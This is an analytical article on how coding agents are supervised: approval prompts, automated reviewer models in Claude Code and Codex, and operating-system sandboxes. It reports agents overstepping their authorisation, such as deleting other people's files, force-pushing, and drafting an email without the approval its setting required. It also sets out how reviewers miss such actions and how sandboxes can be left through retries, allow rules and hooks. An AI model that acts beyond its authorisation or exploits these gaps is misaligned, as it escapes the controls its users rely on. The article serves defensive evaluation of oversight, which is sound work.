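Security researchers studied habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal, long before coding agents existed. Hossain and colleagues summarise three of the best-known studies. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that few Android users paid attention to, or understood, the permissions listed when they installed an app. Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell found in 2010 that people tend to accept a consent dialog without much thought if it resembles boilerplate they have seen before. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Felt found that the effectiveness of browser security warnings depended strongly on their design.

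The third finding means that whether people ignore a warning depends partly on what it looks like. Several features of approval prompts encourage people to ignore them. The prompts look the same each time, appear often and interrupt other work, and the right answer is nearly always yes.

Prompts from coding agents are in one respect harder to answer than the old Android permission screens, which asked for access to something fixed, such as the user's contacts. A coding agent writes a new command for each step, so the user has to judge both what the command does and whether the task calls for it.

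Some developers say they give permission requests little attention. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" because the requests kept looking alike.

### What a 97% approval rate means

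Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. But a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command were acceptable. Let d be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, c the share of those that the user does refuse, and f the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses anyway. Then

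refusal rate = d × c + (1 − d) × f.

Suppose a user never refuses an acceptable request, so f is zero. A 3% refusal rate could then mean that the user catches every bad command and 3% of commands are bad, or that the user catches 15% of bad commands and 20% of commands are bad. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so the experiment needed a planted command to tell them apart.

Anthropic's two figures are difficult to reconcile. If real users also caught only 13.6% of bad commands and refused nothing else, about 22% of all prompts would have to be for bad commands to produce a refusal rate of 3%, which is hard to believe. Either users are more careful in their own projects than the testers were, or many of their refusals are of harmless actions they didn't want.

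Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a shell command because it describes the work in ordinary language and arrives before the agent has started. But people reject plans for many reasons, most of them unrelated to danger. They may prefer another design or notice that they forgot to mention something. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, but not that they should refuse more commands.

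Users may also be selective about which requests they check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Approving a file search at a glance but stopping to check a deletion is a sensible use of limited attention, and it would produce a very high approval rate. However, these answers are self-reported. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing a clearly dangerous command six times out of seven.

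### Letting people write the rules in advance

People who tire of prompts could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assigned tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

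Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In a second group, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in a third group first wrote four standing rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, and set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve each action | Model screens first | Own rules |
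|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

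The rules failed mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when prompted. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 at a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" even for private information, where it would have blocked all the overreach and none of the required work. Participants couldn't have known it would work that well when they wrote the rule, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

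The reason this group approved more at the prompts is less clear. People who would have refused an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, leaving more permissive people to answer it. But that can't fully explain the difference, because the group also let more overreach through when Yan counted the automatic blocks. People may have felt that they had already taken a precaution by choosing "ask", but the study did not test this.

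Yan's model could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, so the second group's result does not test a reviewer like Claude Code's. The model referred all seven overreach actions, but participants approved 46.1% of them.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of the participants who saw the prompt let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. An action beyond the task becomes authorised once an informed user agrees to it. This explanation fits less well for permanently deleting an old timesheet, which 58.6% of the prompted participants with their own rules also approved.

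When Yan's participants decided on every action, they still blocked 59.6% of overreach, far more than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the plainest prompt refused 45% of forbidden requests. The three studies differ in many ways, but one difference, the share of requests that deserved refusal, fits the research on habituation. That share was half in Hossain's study and 7 of 18 in Yan's, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of requests.

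### The choice that current products offer

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents, including Codex, in May and June 2026. They found that the products mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that users could neither inspect nor control in detail. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve any in advance. In its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, users couldn't set permissions.

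A setting's name could also be misleading. With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, said it had inferred permission from the request. Users could turn this behaviour off only by blocking the tool. Codex was clearer, with an explicit switch for automated review that was off by default, but users could only set it for all tools in a session at once. All five products have probably changed since then.

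### When a person's answer is worth having

Asking users to approve fewer actions can make each answer more valuable. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study by Emre Turan, treats a reviewer's attention as limited and finds that asking about more actions can reduce safety. The study did not test people, but Anthropic's figures help illustrate the effect. Suppose an agent makes 100 tool calls, of which 5 are dangerous, and a user catches 17% of dangerous calls in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the harness asks about all 100 and the dangerous calls are spread evenly, the user catches 0.55 of them on average. If it asks only about the riskiest 20, and these include all 5 dangerous calls, the user catches 0.85 on average.

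That is an improvement, but more than four of the five still get through. Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough unless people also look harder at the ones that remain. They might, since people refused more often in the studies where more requests deserved refusal. But none of these experiments tested developers who see two or three serious prompts a day about their own project, which is the case that matters most here.

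The main argument for keeping a person involved is that some decisions depend on facts only that person knows. Wang and colleagues point out that a request such as "fix this bug" leaves out the user's circumstances and tolerance for risk, and that no model can recover information it was never given. The deletion of "old branches" was such a case. Anthropic's experiment doesn't count against this argument, because it measured whether people notice staged commands that are obviously dangerous, which software does better. It didn't test whether people can resolve an ambiguity, which software may lack the information to do.

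Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. OpenAI also requires review before riskier actions in its own use of Codex, but it lets an automated reviewer approve some of them.

Such a review needs a prompt that shows more than a line of shell code. For the branch deletion, it could list the branches by name, show which contain unmerged work and quote the user's original request. Salerno and colleagues also recommend including whether and how the action can be undone, so that the strongest warnings go to the actions that are hardest to reverse. Half a minute is a reasonable time to spend on a decision that could destroy a colleague's work, although an hour a day on prompts is too much.

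Users can also review an agent's results instead of its commands. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it added, altered or deleted. The agent can work without asking about each command, and the user reviews the changes once, at the end. On 112 routine tasks, this required fewer interactions with the user and left the success rate unchanged at 99%. Holding back changes can't undo the exposure of a password that the agent has already read, so YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent opens a sensitive file.

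## Models that approve or block an agent's actions

A second model can answer approval prompts in the user's place. It doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it blocked far more of the staged commands than the testers refused. But it has to infer from the conversation what the user wanted, and it can block only the actions the harness sends it.

Claude Code's automated reviewer works in a setting called auto mode. Anthropic launched auto mode as a research preview in March 2026. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that it might let risky actions through when the user's intent was ambiguous. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan start in auto mode from version 2.1.283, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another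 mode.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Claude Code first applies the user's permission rules, except for very broad allow rules, which it sets aside. A call that matches one of the remaining rules normally skips review. A few calls, such as a command that would delete the user's home folder, go to the reviewer even if an allow rule matches them.

Next, the harness lets through file reads and ordinary edits inside the project. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands, requests to websites, calls to external tools and edits elsewhere on the machine.

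The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's earlier tool calls (except simple lookups) and the action awaiting approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, it also reads CLAUDE.md, which the original version did not. Both the agent and the reviewer therefore read a line such as "never delete remote branches", and the reviewer may block a deletion even if the agent ignores it.

The harness withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewing model because they might sway its decision, and withholds tool results because planted instructions usually arrive through them. In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer did worse on real cases of overreach when it received both the explanations and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

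Without tool results, the reviewer can't always tell whether an action is what the user asked for. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up a list of jobs and cancels number 4127. The reviewer sees the number but not the list, so it can't tell whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect against prompt injection, and has since filled some of the gaps one at a time. For example, before the agent runs a command that would discard uncommitted work, the harness checks whether there is any and shows the reviewer the result. A separate filter scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions.

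Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge an action by what it would do, regardless of how the agent describes it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer has to judge the script's contents. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and a question such as "can we fix this?" doesn't count as permission. Users can adapt three lists in the instructions, which cover the servers and accounts to trust, the actions to block, and the exceptions.

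The default list of blocked actions changes often, and updates can loosen or tighten it. Before version 2.1.203, the reviewer blocked every direct push to a project's default branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the project's own repository, as long as the content breaks no other rule. Version 2.1.200, however, added a general rule against deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name.

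The reviewer decides in up to two stages. In the fast first stage, it answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the same model rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding.

The agent receives each refusal with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. In March the refusal included the reviewer's reason, but since version 2.1.208 it has contained only a fixed notice in most sessions. The user can look through recent refusals and approve one by hand.

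After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the next action, auto mode resumes. The March version ended unattended runs at the same thresholds, but according to the September documentation, the agent now continues without running the blocked action.

An agent can also hand part of its task to a helper agent. The helper receives the main agent's instruction as if it were a user's message, so anything in that instruction looks authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the helper starts, each action as the helper works, and the whole history when it finishes. If the last check finds a problem, the main agent still gets the helper's results, with a warning attached.

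### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a model that reviews only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as running a command outside the sandbox, reaching a blocked website or editing a file outside the permitted folders. Turning the feature on changes who answers these requests but doesn't change the sandbox.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible messages, tool calls with their outputs, and the request, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. It could therefore check who job 4127 belongs to, which Claude Code's reviewer usually can't. But it also reads the agent's explanations and any planted text, both of which Anthropic withholds from Claude Code's reviewer.

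The reviewer model in OpenAI's Codex considers how risky an action is and how clearly the user authorised it. When OpenAI uses Codex internally, the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user's authorisation is strong enough. After a refusal, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer alternative or ask the user. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews of that turn. A user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer reviews it again and may still refuse.

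*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automatic review with 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three. Under manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

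The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This suggests a false-alarm rate of 0.9% if the users were right to approve every request. But people approve nearly everything, so some of the reviewer's refusals may have been correct.

The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic cases of overreach. It missed 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections in the three categories that Trębacz and colleagues used for their main figure, and 9.8% across all categories. They write that the additional misses mostly involved actions not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They also report that people and models testing the system sometimes misled the reviewer, and they don't expect a reviewer of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

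These figures are from April 2026, when the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. By November, Codex 0.164.0 used GPT-5.6 Luna, according to *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

Users can also run Codex with neither the sandbox nor the reviewer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6's unexpected file deletions happened most often in these sessions.

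### Anthropic's first measurements

Anthropic published its first results in March 2026, when the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it didn't belong.

| | False alarms in ordinary work | Missed overreach | Missed data leaks |
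|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slow stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic chose this trade-off so that people could leave the agent running.

The 17% figure is the most informative because it comes from real agent actions, but it is also the least precise. With only 52 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may well miss more often.

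In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated consent to something related as consent to the action itself. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. The request was related to the push but didn't authorise overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that as approval for the new one.

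Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm. People rarely name every command a task needs, so a reviewer that accepted only explicit permission would block much of the work that users expect the agent to do.

To see what these rates mean in practice, suppose that agents take 10,000 actions and 10 of them are dangerous:

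| | Dangerous actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 0.7 of 10 | 849 of 9,990 |
| Both stages | 1.7 of 10 | 40 of 9,990 |

With both stages, about 2 dangerous actions pass and the reviewer blocks about 48 actions, of which 8 are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are mistakes, even with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block. The number of dangerous actions that pass is less certain and could be anywhere from 1 to 3, given the interval for the miss rate.

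The same arithmetic helps with a figure from the software company Gusto. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer does real work. But if each call has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, 10% of sessions with just 26 calls would include a block even if no agent ever did anything dangerous:

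1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

Gusto's reviewer may well have stopped dangerous actions, and a Gusto engineer found the blocks sensible, but we can't tell from the share of sessions with a block whether any of the blocked actions were dangerous.

### Requests that leave the limits open

The first independent test gave a much higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as restarting services and cleaning up branches. Each request has a clear purpose but is deliberately vague about what the agent may touch, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. An answer key specifies which actions the user authorised.

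Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, because the two tests used very different tasks.

Part of the gap is a matter of coverage. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which the reviewer never sees. Among the 160 actions it did see, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones. The formula for coverage from the first section then gives

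19.0% stopped = coverage × 29.7%,

so about 64% of the unauthorised actions reached the reviewer. If all of them had, and the reviewer had judged the extra ones equally well, it would still have missed 70.3%. Coverage therefore explains about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results, and the rest has to come mainly from the cases themselves.

The reviewer also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it saw, compared with 29.7% of the unauthorised ones, so its decisions barely distinguished between the two on these tasks.

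In November, Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, an open-source agent with a similar reviewer. Of the unauthorised actions that reached the reviewers, Claude Code's missed 13 of 24 (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged a different agent's actions. They also don't establish that Claude Code had improved since April, because 13 of 24 is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 72%.

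For 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the rule the agent broke appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool output. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent tries to delete someone else's files, and the reviewer approves the deletion.

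It is debatable whether this is the reviewer's error. A reviewer can't apply a rule that nobody has stated, but under Anthropic's instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised, and a cautious colleague would probably ask before deleting another person's files. The test does show that these reviewers don't reliably treat an unclear request as a reason to stop.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent may delete only files that belong to a certain user and component. The reviewers judged the same recorded actions again, without anyone carrying them out:

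| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The range for Codex comes from two runs. Misses and false alarms both fell, which would be unlikely if the reviewer had only become stricter. But these results are close to the best case, because Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, and a user's own statement of the limits could be incomplete or wrong.

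The first column also shows that a reviewer's verdicts on the same actions can vary. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of the 24 actions in the original run, then 10 and 16 in two later runs. An agent that repeats a blocked action might therefore get it approved. If the reviewer missed each attempt with an independent probability of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are surely not fully independent, but the limit of three blocks in a row makes sense because repeated attempts give the reviewer more chances to miss.

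### Would a better model or more information help?

A stronger reviewing model didn't solve the problem of vague requests. When Yang and colleagues replaced the Codex reviewer's model with GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84. A stronger model for Qwen Code made almost no difference. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slow stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so false alarms also rose, from 23 to 134 on a separate set of 224 authorised actions.

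Showing reviewers the tool outputs helped only when the limits were stated. Yang and colleagues built a common version of the review procedure and ran it in ten settings with nine models. With the original requests, adding tool outputs left the miss rate about the same (58% without, 62% with). With the limits stated, adding them lowered it from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where the command contains only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier output. With the limits stated, the reviewers missed 60% of the unauthorised cancellations without tool outputs and 4% with them.

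This result partly supports Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its reviewer. Anthropic found that showing the reviewer these results, together with the agent's explanations, made it worse at spotting overreach. Yang and colleagues likewise found no overall benefit when requests were vague. But their result counts against the decision when a user states the limits carefully, because a reviewer that never sees who owns the target protects that user less than it could. The experiment included no planted text in what the reviewers read, so it can't show how much safety against prompt injection Claude Code would lose by showing its reviewer more.

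Codex's remaining misses had another cause. Its reviewer rates authorisation and risk separately, and it can approve an action despite a low authorisation rating. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer gave 76 of the 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. Approving actions on those grounds may be reasonable when the agent leaves the sandbox to download a file, but it is a poor policy when the user has just said whose files the agent may delete.

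Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When Yang and colleagues reran the 128 tasks with the extra sentence stating the limits, none of the three agents proposed an unauthorised action in 384 runs. Claude Code left everything in the intended state in 94% of the tasks, up from 25%, and Codex did so in 99%, up from 34%. A user who knows the limits should therefore put them in the request, or in CLAUDE.md if they apply to every task. Anthropic also recommends that teams list their trusted repositories and services in the auto mode settings, so that the reviewer stops blocking routine internal work.

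Users who haven't thought about limits on the agent's actions would need the agent to ask about them. But Anthropic states that auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, though that comparison wasn't randomised. The nudge reduces interruptions but could make vague requests riskier. Neither benchmark measured the nudge's effect.

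The false alarm rate also depends on the kind of work. On a set of banking and Slack tasks, Claude Code's reviewer blocked about 12% of authorised actions, compared with 0.4% in the work of Anthropic's employees. At 12%, the reviewer in the base-rate example above would block about 1,200 harmless actions instead of 40.

### Evidence from use and from outside testers

Anthropic tried to measure how much harm auto mode prevents in everyday use, which benchmarks of vague requests can't show. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged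 sessions with manual approval.

The difference is in the direction one would expect if the reviewer works, but Anthropic didn't assign users to either mode. Some people choose manual approval because the work is risky. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both methods catch the same share of it.

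Other biases could run the opposite way. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, so auto mode sessions may include more actions that could go wrong. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so the comparison for all sessions could differ if the safety systems flag one kind of session more readily than the other.

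Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared with Anthropic some of the attacks that the reviewer missed. Anthropic then changed the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the project and its repository. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught.

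Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had seen some of these attacks while making its changes, so the result on the unseen ones is better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic didn't report whether false alarms rose. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate for ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

A third test compared Claude Code with Codex on prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each in Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

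| | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

With auto mode on, no attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. But this is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, since the models resisted nearly every attack without it and the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The figures for Codex are more informative about reviewers in general. Successful attacks fell by about 69% with Auto-review on, compared with a mode that has neither a reviewer nor a sandbox, so the sandbox may account for some of the drop.

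The comparison between the two products has other limits. Trajectory Labs gave both agents the same browser connection, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol at the highest reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high", about one level lower. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results in August, and Anthropic noted that the update could change the results. By November, Yang and colleagues were testing Claude Code 2.1.311 and Codex 0.164.0.

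Some teams leave less to the reviewer's judgement by specifying in advance which actions it shouldn't approve. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands regardless of how the reviewer would assess them. At Garner Health, a platform manager configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

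## Sandboxes: limits set by the operating system

Permission rules and automated reviewers decide whether a command may start, while a sandbox limits what the command can do once it is running. Programs must go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection, so the system can block an operation regardless of which command led to it or why the agent ran that command.

### What happens when a sandboxed command starts

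Suppose an agent runs a project's tests with `npm test`. The harness has the operating system start the command with reduced permissions, and every process the command starts inherits the same limits, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. If the test runner starts a second program that runs code the agent has just written, the limits still apply. An allow rule for `npm test` doesn't restrict what these processes can do.

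If a test tries to write outside the permitted folders, the operating system blocks the write and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". The command usually fails, and the harness passes the error to the model.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code limits a command's network access in two steps. First, the operating system cuts the command off from the network. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network environment with no connection to the real one. On macOS, the sandbox by default blocks connections except to a proxy, a relay program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. Second, the proxy forwards connections to approved domains and holds or refuses the rest. Programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to approved domains.

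Codex turns off network access by default. If a user turns it on, commands can connect anywhere unless the user also enables a separate domain filter, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

OpenAI's first sandbox for Windows enforced its limits on writing files, but its limit on network access only looked enforced. OpenAI built the sandbox itself because Windows had no ready-made one that suited a coding agent. Windows checked each write against the user's permissions and against those of a special identity created for the sandbox, and allowed it only if both checks passed. For the network, Codex only gave each command settings that made common tools such as Git fail to connect. A program that ignored the settings could still connect. Wiesen calls this limit "advisory", which makes it closer to a rules file than to a sandbox.

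The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the Windows firewall blocks that account's outbound connections. Setting this up requires administrator rights. If a company's policies prevent it, Codex can fall back to the older design, which OpenAI's *Windows* describes as weaker but still useful.

### Codex and Claude Code compared

The table reflects OpenAI's documentation from May and June 2026 and Anthropic's from October 2026. Seatbelt is macOS's built-in sandboxing system. On Linux, bubblewrap restricts which files a process can see and change, and seccomp restricts which operating system functions it can call. WSL2 runs Linux inside Windows.

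| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | Yes | No |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap and seccomp | bubblewrap, with seccomp optional |
| Windows | OpenAI's own sandbox, or the Linux one in WSL2 | Only in WSL2 |
| Folders a command can write to | The project and temporary folders, with some protected paths | The project and a temporary folder, with some protected paths |
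| Files a command can read | Almost all | Almost all |
| Network | Off | Closed until someone approves a domain |
| What it covers | Commands and built-in file operations | Shell commands only |

The first row probably matters most, because Codex uses a sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to turn one on. Even then, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing or the platform doesn't support sandboxing. Users can make Claude Code exit instead, and administrators can require this for a whole organisation.

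The two sandboxes also treat a project's history differently. Git stores the history in the `.git` folder, which Codex makes read-only, so sandboxed commands can't destroy earlier commits or create new ones. Claude Code protects only the configuration and hooks in that folder, so the agent can commit its work without leaving the sandbox, but a mistaken command could damage the history.

In both products, the protected paths include the harness's own settings. In Claude Code, a command that could edit those settings might add a hook, which would run outside the sandbox.

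Other companies introduced similar protections in June 2026. Microsoft (2026) released an early preview of software that lets developers define limits for an agent and has Windows enforce them. GitHub (2026) used this software for local sandboxes in Copilot, which were also released as a preview. The first release isolated only shell commands.

### Containers and hosted machines

A sandbox around each command does not restrict the harness itself. To restrict both, a developer can run the whole harness in a container, which has its own files and network but shares the host's operating system, or in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system. Anthropic recommends this approach for users who also want to contain Claude Code's built-in tools, hooks and connections to external tools.

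OpenAI's hosted version, Codex cloud, runs each task in a container on OpenAI's servers, so a bad command can't reach the developer's computer. Setup scripts run first and can use the network to install the software the project needs. The agent then works offline unless the user has enabled internet access. This suits tasks whose requirements are known in advance, because an offline agent can't download another package if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

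A container protects the machine around it, but not necessarily what is inside it. OpenAI warns that if developers turn off Codex's own sandbox inside a container, a malicious project could send out anything available there. Its example container therefore includes a firewall that permits only listed addresses, and OpenAI advises using the container only with trusted repositories.

### What the limits leave open

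A sandboxed command can delete any project file it has permission to change. Version control can reverse some of this damage, but it can't recover uncommitted work. When Codex starts, it checks whether the folder is under version control and recommends read-only mode if not.

Approved network destinations can be just as risky. Claude Code's sandbox lets through the branch deletion discussed earlier. It also can't detect confidential data in uploads, because its proxy filters by domain name and doesn't inspect the contents of encrypted connections. Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com can allow data to leak, and that programs can sometimes disguise where they are connecting.

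Claude Code's sandbox doesn't apply to the built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages, which follow permission rules instead. If a user hides a folder from sandboxed commands, the agent may still be able to open its files with the Read tool. Hooks and external tools that run on the user's machine are also outside the sandbox and have the user's full access.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude Code also lets the agent ask to retry it outside. The user decides in Manual mode, and the reviewer decides in auto mode. But if an allow rule matches the command, the retry needs no approval from either. A developer who added the rule to avoid repeated prompts may not have realised that it also lets the command run outside the sandbox.

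Turning off prompts makes the sandbox easier to leave in Claude Code and harder to leave in Codex. In Claude Code's bypass mode, retries outside the sandbox run without approval and connections to unapproved domains go through, so with default settings the agent can leave the sandbox whenever it chooses. To enforce the sandbox's limits without prompts, the user has to disable these retries and lock the list of approved domains. If a Codex user turns off prompts but keeps the sandbox, the agent has to stay within its limits because it can't ask to exceed them.

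Vendors also find and fix flaws in the sandboxes themselves. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn retries outside the sandbox back on after a user had turned them off. Before version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy checked the name of a destination but not the address behind it, so an approved name could lead to a service on the user's own machine. Codex also checks addresses, but OpenAI describes the check as best-effort and recommends additional network controls where attackers might try to get around it.

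### Unforeseen commands and unforeseen needs

A sandbox handles novel commands far better than a written rule or a command pattern does. If the operating system blocks writes to a folder, the block applies whether the agent uses a familiar deletion command, an obscure tool or a script it has just written. Whoever sets up the sandbox has to predict which folders and domains the work will require, but not which commands the agent will run.

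That prediction can also be wrong, and then the sandbox blocks legitimate work. Saltzer and Schroeder would have preferred this kind of mistake because the user notices it. But a user whose task is blocked may remove the limit.

Anthropic's troubleshooting advice shows that such needs are ordinary. Docker, which developers use to run containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox. On macOS, neither do Git connections over SSH, a common way to reach a Git server. For Docker, Anthropic suggests exempting particular commands from the sandbox. It suggests the same for Git when the project can't switch to another type of connection. An exempted command runs with the user's full access and no network filter. If it acts on files the agent can edit, the agent can influence what happens outside the sandbox.

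Sometimes a user only needs to allow one more folder or domain, and the command can stay sandboxed. Since version 2.1.271, an agent in auto mode can list the extra domains a command needs, and the reviewer judges them together with the command. Approval covers only that command and ends when it finishes. But if a user answers "Yes, and don't ask again" to a network prompt, the domain stays open in future sessions.

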